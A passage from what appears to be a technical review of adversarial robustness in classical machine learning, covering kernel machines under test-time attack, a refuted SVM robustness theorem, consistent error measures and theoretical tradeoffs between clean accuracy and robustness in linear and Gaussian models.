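A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(x, x′) = exp(−γ‖x − x′‖₂²), which equals 1 when the inputs coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The score is linear in the parameters αᵢ, so the adversarial loss is still convex in them. As a function of x, however, the score is a sum of positive and negative bumps centred on the training inputs. An attacker who starts at x may have to pass through lower scores to reach the highest one within range, and no formula gives its location.

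The same model is linear in a different space. A kernel corresponds to a map φ that turns each input into a list of features, possibly an infinite one, such that k(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′) and f(x) = w·φ(x). If the attacker could change φ(x) directly, all the earlier formulas would apply. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* uses this to replace the intractable problem with

minimise over f: the average of (|yᵢ − f(xᵢ)| + ρ‖w‖₂)²,

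where ρ is the largest allowed change to φ(x). The solver again consists of repeated ridge regressions, now with a kernel.

A real attacker changes x, so the value of this method depends on how far a change in x moves φ(x). For the Gaussian kernel, moving an input by a distance r moves φ(x) by √(2 − 2exp(−γr²)). With γ = 1 and r = 0.5, this is 0.67. A model that withstands every change of that size to φ(x) also withstands every change of size 0.5 to x. Xu and colleagues proved a result of this kind for continuous kernels on bounded inputs. They also gave an example where it fails, a kernel that equals 1 when two inputs are identical and 0 otherwise. With this kernel, any change to an input moves φ(x) by √2, and the SVM gives the same answer for every input outside its training set.

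### A refuted equivalence

In an appendix, Xu and colleagues went further and stated a theorem that, for kernels that decrease with distance, such as the Gaussian, an attacker who moves x by up to r can reach the same highest score as one who moves φ(x) by up to the corresponding distance.

Forghani and Sadoghi Yazdi refuted this with a short counterexample in *Comment on "Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines"* (2013). Take the Gaussian kernel and let w = φ(x) for some input x. The score at any input x′ is k(x, x′), which has its maximum of 1 at x′ = x, so no change to the input x can raise its score. But in feature space the attacker can move φ(x) further in the direction of w, which raises the score to 1.67 when γ = 1 and r = 0.5.

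For the Gaussian kernel, the vectors φ(x) all have length 1, so most points in the feature space correspond to no input. The proof wrongly assumed that these vectors come arbitrarily close to every point in the space. The error doesn't affect the rest of the paper, which never uses the theorem. The useful direction of the theorem still holds, because an attack on φ(x) is always at least as strong as the corresponding attack on x.

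This direction is enough for a certificate. For the Gaussian kernel, no change of size r can flip a prediction if

|f(x)| > ‖w‖₂·√(2 − 2exp(−γr²)).

The counterexample also shows how conservative such a certificate can be. With a score of 1 and ‖w‖₂ = 1, the condition holds only for r up to about 0.83, even though the score is positive everywhere and no change of any size can flip the prediction.

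With a Gaussian kernel, an SVM's norm penalty is no longer exactly equivalent to robustness against a shared attack budget. Xu and colleagues' proof that the two are equal requires classes that are not separable, and the Gaussian kernel can separate any set of distinct training inputs. The penalty then gives only an upper bound on the damage, even for an attacker who changes the feature vector φ(x) directly.

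### Penalising the slope

Another way to keep the problem convex is to approximate the score by a linear function around each training input. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) did this for kernel logistic regression in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*. Within a small radius ε, the attacker can change the score by about ε‖∇f(xᵢ)‖∗, where ‖·‖∗ is the dual norm. The logistic loss rises by at most as much as the margin falls, so they added this amount to the loss of each example. The resulting problem is convex for two classes, but not for more. The method requires a smooth kernel such as the Gaussian, and its solution needs d + 1 coefficients per training example instead of one.

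At the top of the hill in the counterexample, the feature-space bound overestimates the effect of an attack and the slope penalty underestimates it. An attacker who can move the input by 0.5 can lower the score from 1 to 0.78, a drop of 0.22. The feature-space bound gives a drop of 0.67, about three times as large, while the slope penalty gives no drop because the slope at the peak is zero. The feature-space method therefore provides a guarantee that may be too cautious. The slope penalty is more realistic for small perturbations but guarantees nothing at a fixed radius, although training with it made kernel models more robust in Yadav and colleagues' experiments.

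### Kernel machines and networks under attack

Yadav and colleagues also carried out the broadest comparison so far of kernel machines and neural networks under test-time attack, using five image datasets and three tabular ones. Most of the evidence comes from three sets of small greyscale images: FashionMNIST (clothing), KMNIST (Japanese characters) and QMNIST (digits). The kernel machines used Gaussian and Laplacian kernels with the squared, hinge or logistic loss. The neural networks were mainly a fully connected network and LeNet, a small convolutional network. They attacked each image model with PGD and a stronger version that adapts its step size, and reported the lower of the two accuracies.

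Kernel machines lost accuracy more slowly than normally trained networks as the attacks grew stronger. Their advantage reached 40 percentage points in ten-class tasks and 70 in two-class tasks. The largest gap described, 70.3 points, was between logistic regression with a Gaussian kernel and the fully connected network on one pair of FashionMNIST classes, at a max-norm radius of 20/255. These are the best cases rather than averages, although kernel machines were ahead in most two-class comparisons at larger radii.

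On KMNIST at twice that radius, some kernel machines even outperformed adversarially trained networks, while others did worse.

| Model on KMNIST, max-norm radius 40/255 | Accuracy under attack |
| --- | --- |
| Gaussian kernel, logistic loss | 73.4% |
| LeNet, adversarially trained | 28.0% |
| Fully connected network, adversarially trained | 20.1% |
| Gaussian kernel, hinge loss (SVM) | 16.2% |
| Gaussian kernel, squared loss | 12.5% |

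The three kernel machines in the table have the same type of kernel, so the kernel alone can't explain the logistic model's high score. That model was also less accurate on clean images than almost all the others, so part of its advantage may come from the familiar tradeoff between accuracy and robustness.

Earlier results on the robustness of kernel SVMs are mixed. In a 2021 thesis, Wang concluded that SVMs with linear and Gaussian kernels are not robust. Han and Rubinstein found in 2017 that carefully reducing the smoothness of a Gaussian SVM made it much harder to evade.

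Tuning probably accounts for some of the disagreement. Yadav and colleagues found that robustness increased with less smooth kernels and with shorter length scales, which make the kernel fall off faster with distance. The ridge penalty made little difference until it was large enough to reduce clean accuracy. They chose settings by clean validation accuracy, so they didn't select for robustness directly. But they searched different grids for different losses, which makes it harder to separate the effect of the loss from that of the tuning. They also found that a kernel that learns which directions in the data matter could become less robust as it did more of this learning.

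A short length scale can also make an attack fail even though a damaging perturbation exists, a problem called gradient masking. Suppose the Gaussian kernel is exp(−r²/(2σ²)) and the nearest training input is 10 units away. With σ = 4, that input contributes 0.04 to the score, but with σ = 1 it contributes about 10⁻²². The score is then almost flat, so a search that follows its slope may make no progress. Yadav and colleagues checked for masking with an attack that estimates slopes from the model's outputs alone. They found clear masking only in random-feature approximations of the Laplacian kernel, where this attack reduced accuracy substantially more than the gradient-based attack did.

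That check makes masking less likely for the other kernel machines but doesn't rule it out, since an attack that compares nearby outputs also works poorly where those outputs barely differ. All the image attacks maximised the same loss, and Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that attacks designed for networks might overstate the robustness of kernel machines. They consider this unlikely because kernel machines should have smooth loss surfaces. They provide no certificates, so the accuracies measured under attack are upper limits on the true robust accuracies.

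The choice of datasets also matters, because Yadav and colleagues deliberately used simple tasks on which kernel machines are competitive. On the harder CIFAR-10 images, kernel machines beat the fully connected network in four of five randomly chosen class pairs, but by at most 4 points. LeNet did about as well as the kernel machines against Euclidean attacks and better against max-norm attacks. A much larger convolutional network lost accuracy under attack faster than LeNet, so the small size of the networks doesn't explain the kernel machines' advantage on the simpler images. The evidence supports kernel machines as a fairly robust choice for small, simple images, but the CIFAR-10 results give little reason to expect the same advantage on harder ones.

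## Which errors under attack show a fault in the model

The error rates under attack given so far count an attack as successful if the model's answer no longer matches the input's original label. This is fair as long as the perturbed input still belongs to its original class. But a large enough perturbation can turn a 3 into a real 7, and the usual measure then counts the correct answer, 7, as an error. Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018) argue in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* that a model shouldn't be penalised for such an answer. If two inputs from different classes lie within ε of each other, any classifier that gets both right must change its answer between them, and the usual measure counts both as vulnerable.

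This also happens on a standard benchmark for deep networks. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked their best CIFAR-10 network at a max-norm radius of 8/255, and it misclassified 2,629 of 10,000 test images. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then classified those attacked images. An image counted as still fitting its label if two of the four classified it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images no longer fitted their labels, and leaving them out raises the network's accuracy under attack from 73.71% to 79.49%. This is a rough estimate because there were only three human raters, but most of the network's errors were on images that still fitted their labels.

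### Four error measures

Vilucchio and colleagues call an attack consistent if it changes the model's prediction but leaves the true score of the input unchanged. If it changes the true score as well, the attack is inconsistent. They use this distinction to separate several kinds of error:

- The ordinary error is the share of inputs that the model gets wrong without an attack.
- The robust error is the share for which some perturbation within the radius makes the prediction differ from the original label.
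- The consistent robust error is the same share when the attacker must preserve the true score.
- The consistent boundary error is the share that the model gets right before a consistent attack and wrong after it.

Both robust errors include inputs that the model gets wrong even without an attack, so the consistent robust error is the ordinary error plus the consistent boundary error. *Adversarial robustness for latent models* (2021) uses the term boundary risk for the difference between the robust error and the ordinary error under unrestricted attacks.

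### What a consistent attack can exploit

Suppose the true score is linear, w₀·x, where w₀ contains the true weights. A consistent attack must leave this score unchanged, so its perturbation δ must be orthogonal to w₀ (w₀·δ = 0). Such a perturbation has no effect on a model whose weights are a multiple of w₀. For any other model, the attacker can exploit only the component of the fitted weights orthogonal to w₀.

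For example, let the fitted weights be w = (3, −4) and the true weights (1, −2). A consistent attacker must change the first feature twice as much as the second to keep the true score unchanged. At a max-norm radius of 1, the largest such change is (1, 0.5), which moves the fitted score by 3 − 2 = 1, while an unrestricted attacker can move it by 7.

For a model without an offset, Vilucchio and colleagues prove that a consistent attack on x exists if and only if

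ε·D ≥ |w·x|, where D = min over t of ‖w − t·w₀‖∗.

D is the distance, measured in the dual norm, from the fitted weights to the nearest multiple of the true weights. In the example it is 1, at t = 2. For a Euclidean attacker, D = ‖w‖₂√(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the two weight vectors, meaning the cosine of the angle between them. If the inputs are Gaussian with mean zero and the fitted score has standard deviation s, then

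share of inputs that admit a consistent attack = 2Φ(εD/s) − 1.

This is the earlier formula for unrestricted attacks with D in place of ‖w‖∗.

The same geometry applies to regression. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (Donhauser, Ţifrea et al., 2021) splits the error in the fitted weights into parts parallel and orthogonal to w₀. Suppose the features are independent standard Gaussians, the targets contain no noise and the standard risk is 0.18. If the error in the weights is entirely parallel to w₀, a consistent attack adds nothing to the risk. If half of the squared error is orthogonal to w₀, a consistent attack of Euclidean radius 0.4 raises the risk to 0.28.

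### An example with 400 dimensions

Suppose a classifier has 400 independent Gaussian features, each with variance 1/400, so a typical input has length 1. The attacker can move an input by a Euclidean distance of 0.05, and the correlation between the fitted and true weights is 0.9. With ‖w‖₂ = 1, the score has standard deviation s = 1/√400 = 0.05, and D = √(1 − 0.81) ≈ 0.436. An unrestricted attacker can flip 2Φ(1) − 1 = 68% of predictions, and a consistent attacker can flip 2Φ(0.436) − 1 = 34%.

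Some of these flips would correct a wrong prediction, so the shares aren't error rates. The table compares the fitted model's error rates on labels without noise with those of the true rule and of a classifier that always predicts +1.

| Measure | Fitted model | True rule | Always +1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary error | 14.4% | 0% | 50% |
| Robust error | 68.4% | 68.3% | 50% |
| Consistent robust error | 36.8% | 0% | 50% |
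| Consistent boundary error | 22.4% | 0% | 0% |

The true rule never makes a mistake, but its robust error is almost the same as the fitted model's because 68% of inputs lie within 0.05 of the true boundary. The constant classifier has a lower robust error than either. The consistent robust error ranks the three sensibly. The consistent boundary error is zero for the constant classifier, so this measure is informative only alongside the ordinary error.

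Better alignment with the true weights reduces only the share of predictions that a consistent attacker can flip. At a correlation of 0.99, that share is 11%, while an unrestricted attacker can still flip 68%. Both attackers can flip more predictions when there are more features. With 10,000 features, the same radius and a correlation of 0.9, even a consistent attacker can flip 97%. More training data improves alignment, but Vilucchio and colleagues note that if the true weights can take any real values, no estimator aligns perfectly with them from a finite sample. If the true weights are sparse or discrete, enough data can sometimes recover them exactly.

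A model's vulnerability also depends on the directions in which its fitted weights differ from the true ones. Vilucchio and colleagues show that when two models are equally well aligned with the truth, the one with weight errors in directions where the inputs hardly vary is more vulnerable than the one with errors in high-variance directions. Boundary tilting, described earlier, is an extreme case.

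### Accurate models that fail under consistent attack

Suggala and colleagues prove that a linear classifier can have nearly optimal accuracy and still fail on at least 95% of inputs under attacks that preserve the true class. Their classifier has the true weights on the relevant features and tiny weights on many irrelevant ones.

Suppose the two classes have means w₀ and −w₀ with ‖w₀‖₂ = 3, and every feature has noise of standard deviation 1. The model's weights are w₀ on the relevant features and ±0.01 on 10,000 irrelevant ones. Its ordinary error is 0.22%, compared with a lowest possible error of 0.13%. Shifting every irrelevant feature by 0.18 against the sign of its weight lowers the margin by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.18 = 18, which is twice the average margin of 9. The model then errs on 99.8% of inputs. The true score does not depend on the irrelevant features, so this attack is consistent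 even in the strict sense, and the errors are clearly the model's fault.

### Overparameterization

*The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training* (2022) reviews earlier research on linear models, which found that robust error after adversarial training gets worse as models become more overparameterized. *Classification and Adversarial examples in an Overparameterized Linear Model* (2021) traces adversarial examples to interpolation, which can cause them even when there is no label noise and the number of samples approaches infinity.

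Vilucchio and colleagues found that the effect depends on which error one measures. In their model, d hidden Gaussian variables determine the label through a linear rule. The learner sees p noisy features derived from these variables, and the attacker perturbs the hidden variables. They calculated the errors in the limit where d, p and the number of training examples n grow in proportion. They tuned the ridge penalty and the training radius for each setting.

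As p/n rose over the plotted range, the robust error and the consistent boundary error stayed roughly flat or rose slightly, while the consistent robust error fell. It fell because the ordinary error dropped by more than the consistent boundary error rose. The model made fewer mistakes without an attack, though attackers could overturn slightly more correct predictions.

With extreme overparameterization, both consistent errors change direction. For logistic loss and Euclidean attacks, Vilucchio and colleagues proved that the consistent robust error eventually rises with p/n and the consistent boundary error falls. Their formulas imply that the ordinary error approaches 50%, so the boundary error falls because the model makes fewer correct predictions that an attack could change. For an attack as strong as the one in the 400-dimension example, the consistent robust error approaches 84% and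 the consistent boundary error approaches 34%.

A two-layer neural network trained on data from the same model reproduced the trends for moderate overparameterization as p rose from 1,000 to 16,000. For image data, Vilucchio and colleagues used 0s and 1s from MNIST, and sandals and ankle boots from FashionMNIST. They relabelled the images with a linear classifier on random features so that they knew the true score. The consistent boundary error rose with overparameterization, but whether the consistent robust error rose or fell depended on the amount of training data. So there is no general answer to whether extra parameters make a model more robust, and the theory doesn't cover networks that learn their own features.

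### Unchanged score or unchanged class

Requiring the true score to stay the same excludes many attacks that expose real mistakes. If an attacker lowers the true score from 2 to 1.5, the true class is still +1, so a model that now predicts −1 is wrong. Suggala and colleagues therefore require only that the true class stays the same and that the model was right before the attack. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) also requires the true class to stay the same, but includes inputs that the model misclassified before the attack.

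In the 400-dimension example, the fitted model's robust error is 62.5% if the attacker must preserve only the true class. This is much closer to the unrestricted error of 68.4% than to the consistent error of 36.8%. Inputs for which every successful attack changes the true class make up only 5.9% of the total. Vilucchio and colleagues acknowledge that their consistent measures are lower bounds on the vulnerability to class-preserving attacks, and in this example the bound is far below the actual error.

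The true rule also has zero error under the class-based measure, so this measure is the better test when the true score fully determines the label. When labels are partly random, requiring an unchanged score is more natural, because any change in the score alters the probability of each label. Vilucchio and colleagues suggest allowing small changes in the true score as an extension.

All these measures miss the opposite fault, where the true class changes but the model's answer doesn't. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, calls such inputs invariance-based adversarial examples. Image classifiers trained to withstand norm-bounded attacks were more vulnerable to these examples than undefended classifiers. The attacks in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) produced them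 even within radii where a classifier was provably robust. Such a proof guarantees only that the prediction stays the same, so it doesn't rule out these errors.

*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) recommends comparing the model's answer with the true class of the altered input, which counts both faults. An attack then succeeds if it moves the input to any point where the model and the true rule disagree. In the 400-dimension example, the attacker can do this for 77% of inputs against the fitted model and for none against the true rule.

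### When nobody knows the true rule

*Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) objects that this last measure is usually impossible to calculate, because nobody has labelled the perturbed inputs. The consistent measures need more than labels, because they depend on the true score. Human raters can judge which class an altered image belongs to, as in the CIFAR-10 study, but they can't supply an exact score, so D is unknown for a real linear model. But D is never larger than ‖w‖∗, so the usual worst-case formula still gives an upper limit on the damage from consistent attacks. Vilucchio and colleagues therefore suggest penalising the dual norm in training.

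Training against consistent attacks alone also requires knowing the truth. Donhauser and colleagues point out that in linear regression this means knowing the direction of w₀, which is enough to recover the true weights if the data contain no noise. Ordinary adversarial training includes perturbations that cross the true boundary, which act like wrong labels. In their classification experiments, only one feature determined the class, and the max-norm radius was 0.1. About 8% of training examples lay close enough to the true boundary for a perturbation to cross it, but training with consistent and with unrestricted perturbations gave similar robust errors. At small radii, not knowing the truth may therefore be a bigger obstacle to measuring robustness than to training for it.

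### What the attacker wants

Some attackers don't care whether the true class changes. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) describes a definition for attackers who only want a different prediction, whether or not the original one was right. A spammer needs the message to remain spam, because they can't sell anything with a message that has become legitimate. For spam, it makes sense not to count attacks that change the true class.

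The answer is different if the attacker changes a record rather than the thing it describes. Falsifying a patient's blood pressure reading doesn't change the patient's condition, so the original label remains correct however false the reading is. Diochnos and colleagues call this the corrupted-instance setting, and the usual robust error is the right measure here. By that measure, even the true rule would fail on 68% of inputs in the 400-dimension example. Better weights can't fix that, so the defender has to protect the readings or collect others that are harder to falsify.

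## The accuracy cost of robustness with unlimited data

A defender who can't stop an attacker from falsifying inputs can still choose weights that predict better under attack but somewhat worse on clean data. This tradeoff is hard to see with a finite training set, because poorly estimated weights can also make a model do badly on either kind of input. With unlimited data, the defender knows the distribution exactly. If no single model is then best on both clean and attacked inputs, the tradeoff comes from the problem itself rather than from limited data.

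### Regression: shrinking the true weights

Take the earlier regression setting, with independent standard Gaussian features and a Euclidean attacker of radius ε, and let the noise in the targets y = w₀·x + noise have standard deviation σ. A model with weights w leaves a residual of (w₀ − w)·x plus the noise. The first part has variance ‖w − w₀‖₂², so

standard risk = s² = σ² + ‖w − w₀‖₂².

The true weights w₀ minimise this. The adversarial risk, by the closed form given earlier, rises with both s and ‖w‖₂.

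Javanmard and colleagues used these formulas to find every best compromise, meaning every w for which no other weights lower one risk without raising the other. Both risks depend only on the length of w and its distance from w₀. Among all vectors of a given length, the one that points along w₀ is closest to w₀, so turning w towards w₀ without changing its length lowers both risks. Making w longer than w₀ raises both. Every best compromise is therefore kw₀ for some k between 0 and 1, the true weight vector shrunk towards zero.

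The table gives both risks when σ = 1, ‖w₀‖₂ = 1 and ε = 0.5.

| Share of the true weights kept (k) | Standard risk | Adversarial risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| 90% | 1.01 | 1.93 |
| 75% | 1.06 | 1.82 |
| 52% | 1.23 | 1.76 |
| 0% | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The most robust model shrinks the true weights to about 52% of their size. Shrinking them further raises both risks, so the best compromises run from 52% to 100%. Under attack, the true weights do slightly worse than a model that always predicts zero. Shrinking the weights to 90% adds only 0.01 to the standard risk and takes 0.11 off the adversarial risk, because the standard risk is flat at its minimum, while the adversarial risk still has a slope there. At attack radii above about 0.89, the most robust model's weights are all zero.

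Whether accuracy and robustness conflict depends on the noise. If σ = 0, the true weights leave no residual. Shrinking them creates errors that the attacker amplifies, as in the earlier case with a single training example. As long as ε is below √(2/π) ≈ 0.80, this increases the adversarial loss more than the smaller weights reduce it, so the true weights are both the most accurate and the most robust. At ε = 1 the conflict returns, and the most robust model's weights are half the true ones.

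Javanmard and colleagues also proved that adversarial training achieves all the best trade-offs between accuracy and robustness as the number of examples per feature grows without limit, with each training radius giving one point on the curve. *Robust Linear Regression* (2023) extends the analysis to other norms and to correlated features. For each attack strength, it gives a threshold on the standard risk above which accuracy and robustness no longer conflict. In the table, that threshold is 1.23, because accepting a higher standard risk brings no further robustness.

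### One reliable feature and many weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives the best-known argument that accuracy and robustness conflict in classification. In its construction, the two classes are equally common. The first feature equals the label y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features is Gaussian with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

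Let d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. A single weak feature barely helps predict the class, but the average of the weak features has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. If p = 0.95, the first feature is right only 95% of the time. A max-norm attacker with radius 2η = 0.06 can shift every weak feature from mean ηy to mean −ηy. The average then has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time, while the first feature, which is always 1 or −1, hardly changes.

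Tsipras and colleagues proved that this affects every classifier, linear or not. If the accuracy on clean data is at least 1 − δ, the accuracy under attack is at most

δ·p/(1 − p).

With p = 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate on clean data can be at most 19% accurate under attack, and one that is 96% accurate at most 76%.

The proof compares the classifier's inputs with and without the attack. On clean data, the first feature disagrees with the weak features in 5% of cases, and the weak features indicate the correct class. To reach 99% accuracy, the classifier must follow the weak features in at least 80% of these disagreements. Under attack, the disagreements make up 95% of cases, and the weak features now indicate the wrong class. These attacked inputs have exactly the same distribution as clean inputs from the other class with a misleading first feature, so the classifier still follows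 the weak features at least 80% of the time. It is therefore correct in at most 20% of these cases, or 19% of all cases. In the remaining 5% of cases, all the features indicate the wrong class.

If the means of the weak features are slightly larger (η ≥ 4/√d) and p is at most 0.975, an ordinary SVM is over 99% accurate on clean data and under 1% accurate under attack. Adversarial training puts all the weight on the first feature, because each unit of weight on a weak feature adds η to the average margin but lets the attacker subtract 2η. The resulting accuracy is p, both on clean data and under attack.

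Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in linear classifiers that separate 5s from 7s in MNIST. Ordinary training gave weight to pixels with almost no correlation with the label, while adversarial training gave no weight to pixels whose correlation was below a threshold. Ordinary training on only the few most strongly correlated pixels produced a more robust classifier than adversarial training did. Adding more weakly correlated pixels raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness.

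### Gaussian classes and the choice of norm

Gaussian classes show more exactly when the conflict arises. Let the inputs of the two classes have means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ, and let the classes be equally common. An attacker can move every input of class y by −yz, where z is a fixed vector of norm at most ε. This turns the problem into ordinary classification with means μ − z and z − μ, so no classifier can have a lower error under attack than the best ordinary classifier has on the shifted classes. The attacker's best z brings the two means as close together as possible, measured relative to the noise. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, restate a result of Bhagoji and colleagues that a linear classifier reaches this limit. Its weights are

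w = Σ⁻¹(μ − z),

whereas the best standard weights are Σ⁻¹μ.

If the features are independent with variance 1 and the attacker's perturbation is bounded in Euclidean norm, the best z points along μ. Subtracting z from μ then shortens μ without changing its direction, so the same classifier is best with and without an attack.

A max-norm attacker can subtract up to ε from the absolute value of every entry of μ. The best robust weights are therefore the entries of μ moved towards zero by ε, and features whose means are smaller than ε in absolute value get no weight. This operation, called soft-thresholding, changes the relative sizes of the weights unless all nonzero means have the same absolute value.

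In the earlier example with 17 features, the first has mean 2y and the other 16 have mean 0.5y. The best standard classifier gives the first feature a weight of 2 and each of the others a weight of 0.5. The table compares it with the best robust classifier at three max-norm radii.

| Radius | Clean error, best standard | Clean error, best robust | Error under attack, best standard | Error under attack, best robust |
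| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.23% | 0.24% | 0.67% | 0.65% |
| 0.25 | 0.23% | 0.32% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.23% | 2.3% | 14.4% | 6.7% |

At small radii the two classifiers are nearly interchangeable. At 0.5 the weak features drop out entirely, and the clean error rises tenfold.

In *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification*, Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban (2021) showed that for independent features and a max-norm attacker, the two classifiers coincide only if all nonzero means have the same absolute value and that value is at least ε. They consider such symmetry unrealistic, so accuracy and robustness normally conflict to some degree. But they proved that the loss of clean accuracy grows no faster than the square of the radius when the radius is small, and that it shrinks very quickly toward zero as the classes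 move apart. In the example, their bound covers radii up to 0.4, so it doesn't apply to the last row.

A problem can also be hopeless under attack even when robustness and accuracy on clean data don't conflict. Dan and colleagues compare two problems with d independent features. In the first, every feature has mean 6y/√d. In the second, one feature has mean 6y and the rest have mean zero. In both, the best classifier misclassifies about one in a billion clean inputs. With 10,000 features, a max-norm attacker of radius 0.06 makes the two classes of the first problem identical, so no classifier can do better than guessing, while the second problem stays almost as easy as it was. At a slightly smaller radius, equal weights are the best choice for the first problem on both clean and attacked data, but they still misclassify nearly half of the attacked inputs. So a steep drop in accuracy under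 attack isn't evidence that a more robust model would have been less accurate on clean data.

### Unequal class sizes

The Euclidean result changes when one class is more common. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, let class +1 make up a share π of the inputs and kept the features independent with variance 1. The best standard classifier predicts +1 if x·μ exceeds ½ln((1 − π)/π). The best robust classifier divides this threshold by 1 − ε/‖μ‖₂, which moves the boundary further toward the rare class. More inputs of the common class lie near the standard boundary, so the benefit of protecting them outweighs the extra mistakes on the rare class.

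Dobriban and colleagues plot the case ‖μ‖₂ = 1, π = 0.2 and ε = 0.5, where the threshold doubles from 0.69 to 1.39. The formulas give these rates:

| Classifier | Clean error | Error under attack | Rare class detected, clean data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best standard | 11.2% | 20.8% | 62% |
| Best robust | 13.7% | 18.6% | 35% |
| Always the common class | 20% | 20% | 0% |

Robustness lowers overall accuracy by 2.5 percentage points, and almost all of the loss is in the rare class. If the rare class is fraud, the robust classifier misses nearly two thirds of fraud cases even without an attack. Dobriban and colleagues also proved that for any classifier there is a linear one with weights μ that does at least as well on both accuracy and robustness, so a neural network could not avoid this trade-off even with unlimited data.

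The best standard classifier makes the most errors when the classes are balanced, because the class sizes then don't help predict the label. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues showed that at large enough radii, the clean error of the best robust classifier instead has a local minimum at balance. With one feature of mean y and a radius of 0.75, going from a 50:50 split to 40:60 lowers the standard classifier's error from 15.9% to 15.4% but raises the robust classifier's clean error from 15.9% to 19.1%.

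When three classes lie along a line, the middle one occupies a strip between two parallel boundaries. If the strip is narrower than 2ε, an attacker can push every input out of it, so the strip lowers accuracy on the outer classes without protecting any input from the middle class. Dobriban and colleagues found that the best robust classifier of this form either gives the middle class a strip wider than 2ε or never predicts that class. A tiny change in the class proportions can switch the best classifier from one to the other.

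### Is the conflict inherent?

These theorems prove that a conflict can exist, but each relies on premises that real problems may not meet. One is that the classes overlap or the labels are noisy. If the reliable feature in the construction by Tsipras and colleagues were always right (p = 1), it would give perfect accuracy with and without an attack, and their bound would place no limit on robust accuracy. More generally, *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) proves that if inputs from different classes are always at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and robust at radius r. After a change smaller than r, an input is still closer to its own class than to any other, so a classifier that picks the nearest class gets it right. According to Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues, the same work found that the classes in benchmark image datasets are far enough apart to meet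 this condition. However, distances between sampled images can only overstate the separation in the full population, so the finding is suggestive but not conclusive.

The nearest-class rule is usually not linear, so a linear model needs a stronger condition to be both accurate and robust. If a flat boundary separates the classes with a gap of r on each side, one linear classifier has perfect clean and robust accuracy. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) points out that many other boundaries are equally accurate on clean data but less robust. Robustness does not reduce accuracy in this case, but choosing a boundary by clean accuracy alone does not favor the robust one. Without such a gap, a linear model can have to trade accuracy for robustness where a more flexible model would not, as in the earlier example of images with vertical and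 horizontal lines.

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) argues that the tradeoff should disappear with infinite data if perturbations leave the probability of each label unchanged. In classification, if x and x + δ have the same label probabilities, they have the same most likely label. The best standard classifier predicts that label for both, so the attacker can't change its answer. This classifier is therefore also the best robust classifier.

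The constructions above all violate this condition. In the 10,000-feature example, the weak features of a typical clean input favour the true class by odds of about e¹⁸ to 1. After the attack they favour the other class just as strongly, and the first feature can reduce those odds by a factor of at most 19. Someone who knew the distribution exactly and saw only the altered input would therefore put the odds of the other class at more than three million to one. In regression, the attack likewise changes the true score w₀·x.

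Vilucchio and colleagues (2026) make this reply precise for linear models. They show that with noiseless labels, the consistent robust error at radius ε equals the usual robust error at the smaller radius εD/‖w‖∗, where D is the distance from the fitted weights to the nearest multiple of the true ones. In the earlier 400-dimension example, a radius of 0.05 shrinks to 0.022 when the correlation with the true weights is 0.9, and to 0.007 when it is 0.99. With unlimited data and a linear true relationship, the smaller radius goes to zero, so the most accurate model is also the most robust.

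So the theorems on conflict apply to an attacker who falsifies a record while the label stays fixed, as with the altered blood pressure reading. They are much less relevant to imperceptible changes to photographs, which don't change people's answers. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* cites human vision as proof that a robust and accurate classifier exists. Tsipras and colleagues had already questioned that kind of argument. They noted that people are less accurate than trained models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle features that people ignore. If they are right, the last few points of benchmark accuracy could depend on features an attacker can overwrite, much as the step from 95% to 99% does in their construction.

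*Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) describes another way accuracy and robustness can conflict. If a model's robustness is below one half, raising its accuracy on clean inputs lowers its accuracy on perturbed ones. Suppose a perturbation flips 60% of a two-class model's predictions, regardless of whether they were right. A model that is 90% accurate on clean data is then right 42% of the time, and one that is 99% accurate is right 40.2% of the time. This happens because the perturbation corrects some of the model's mistakes. A worst-case attacker would not perturb inputs the model already gets wrong, so the effect applies more to noise and other indiscriminate changes than to deliberate attacks.

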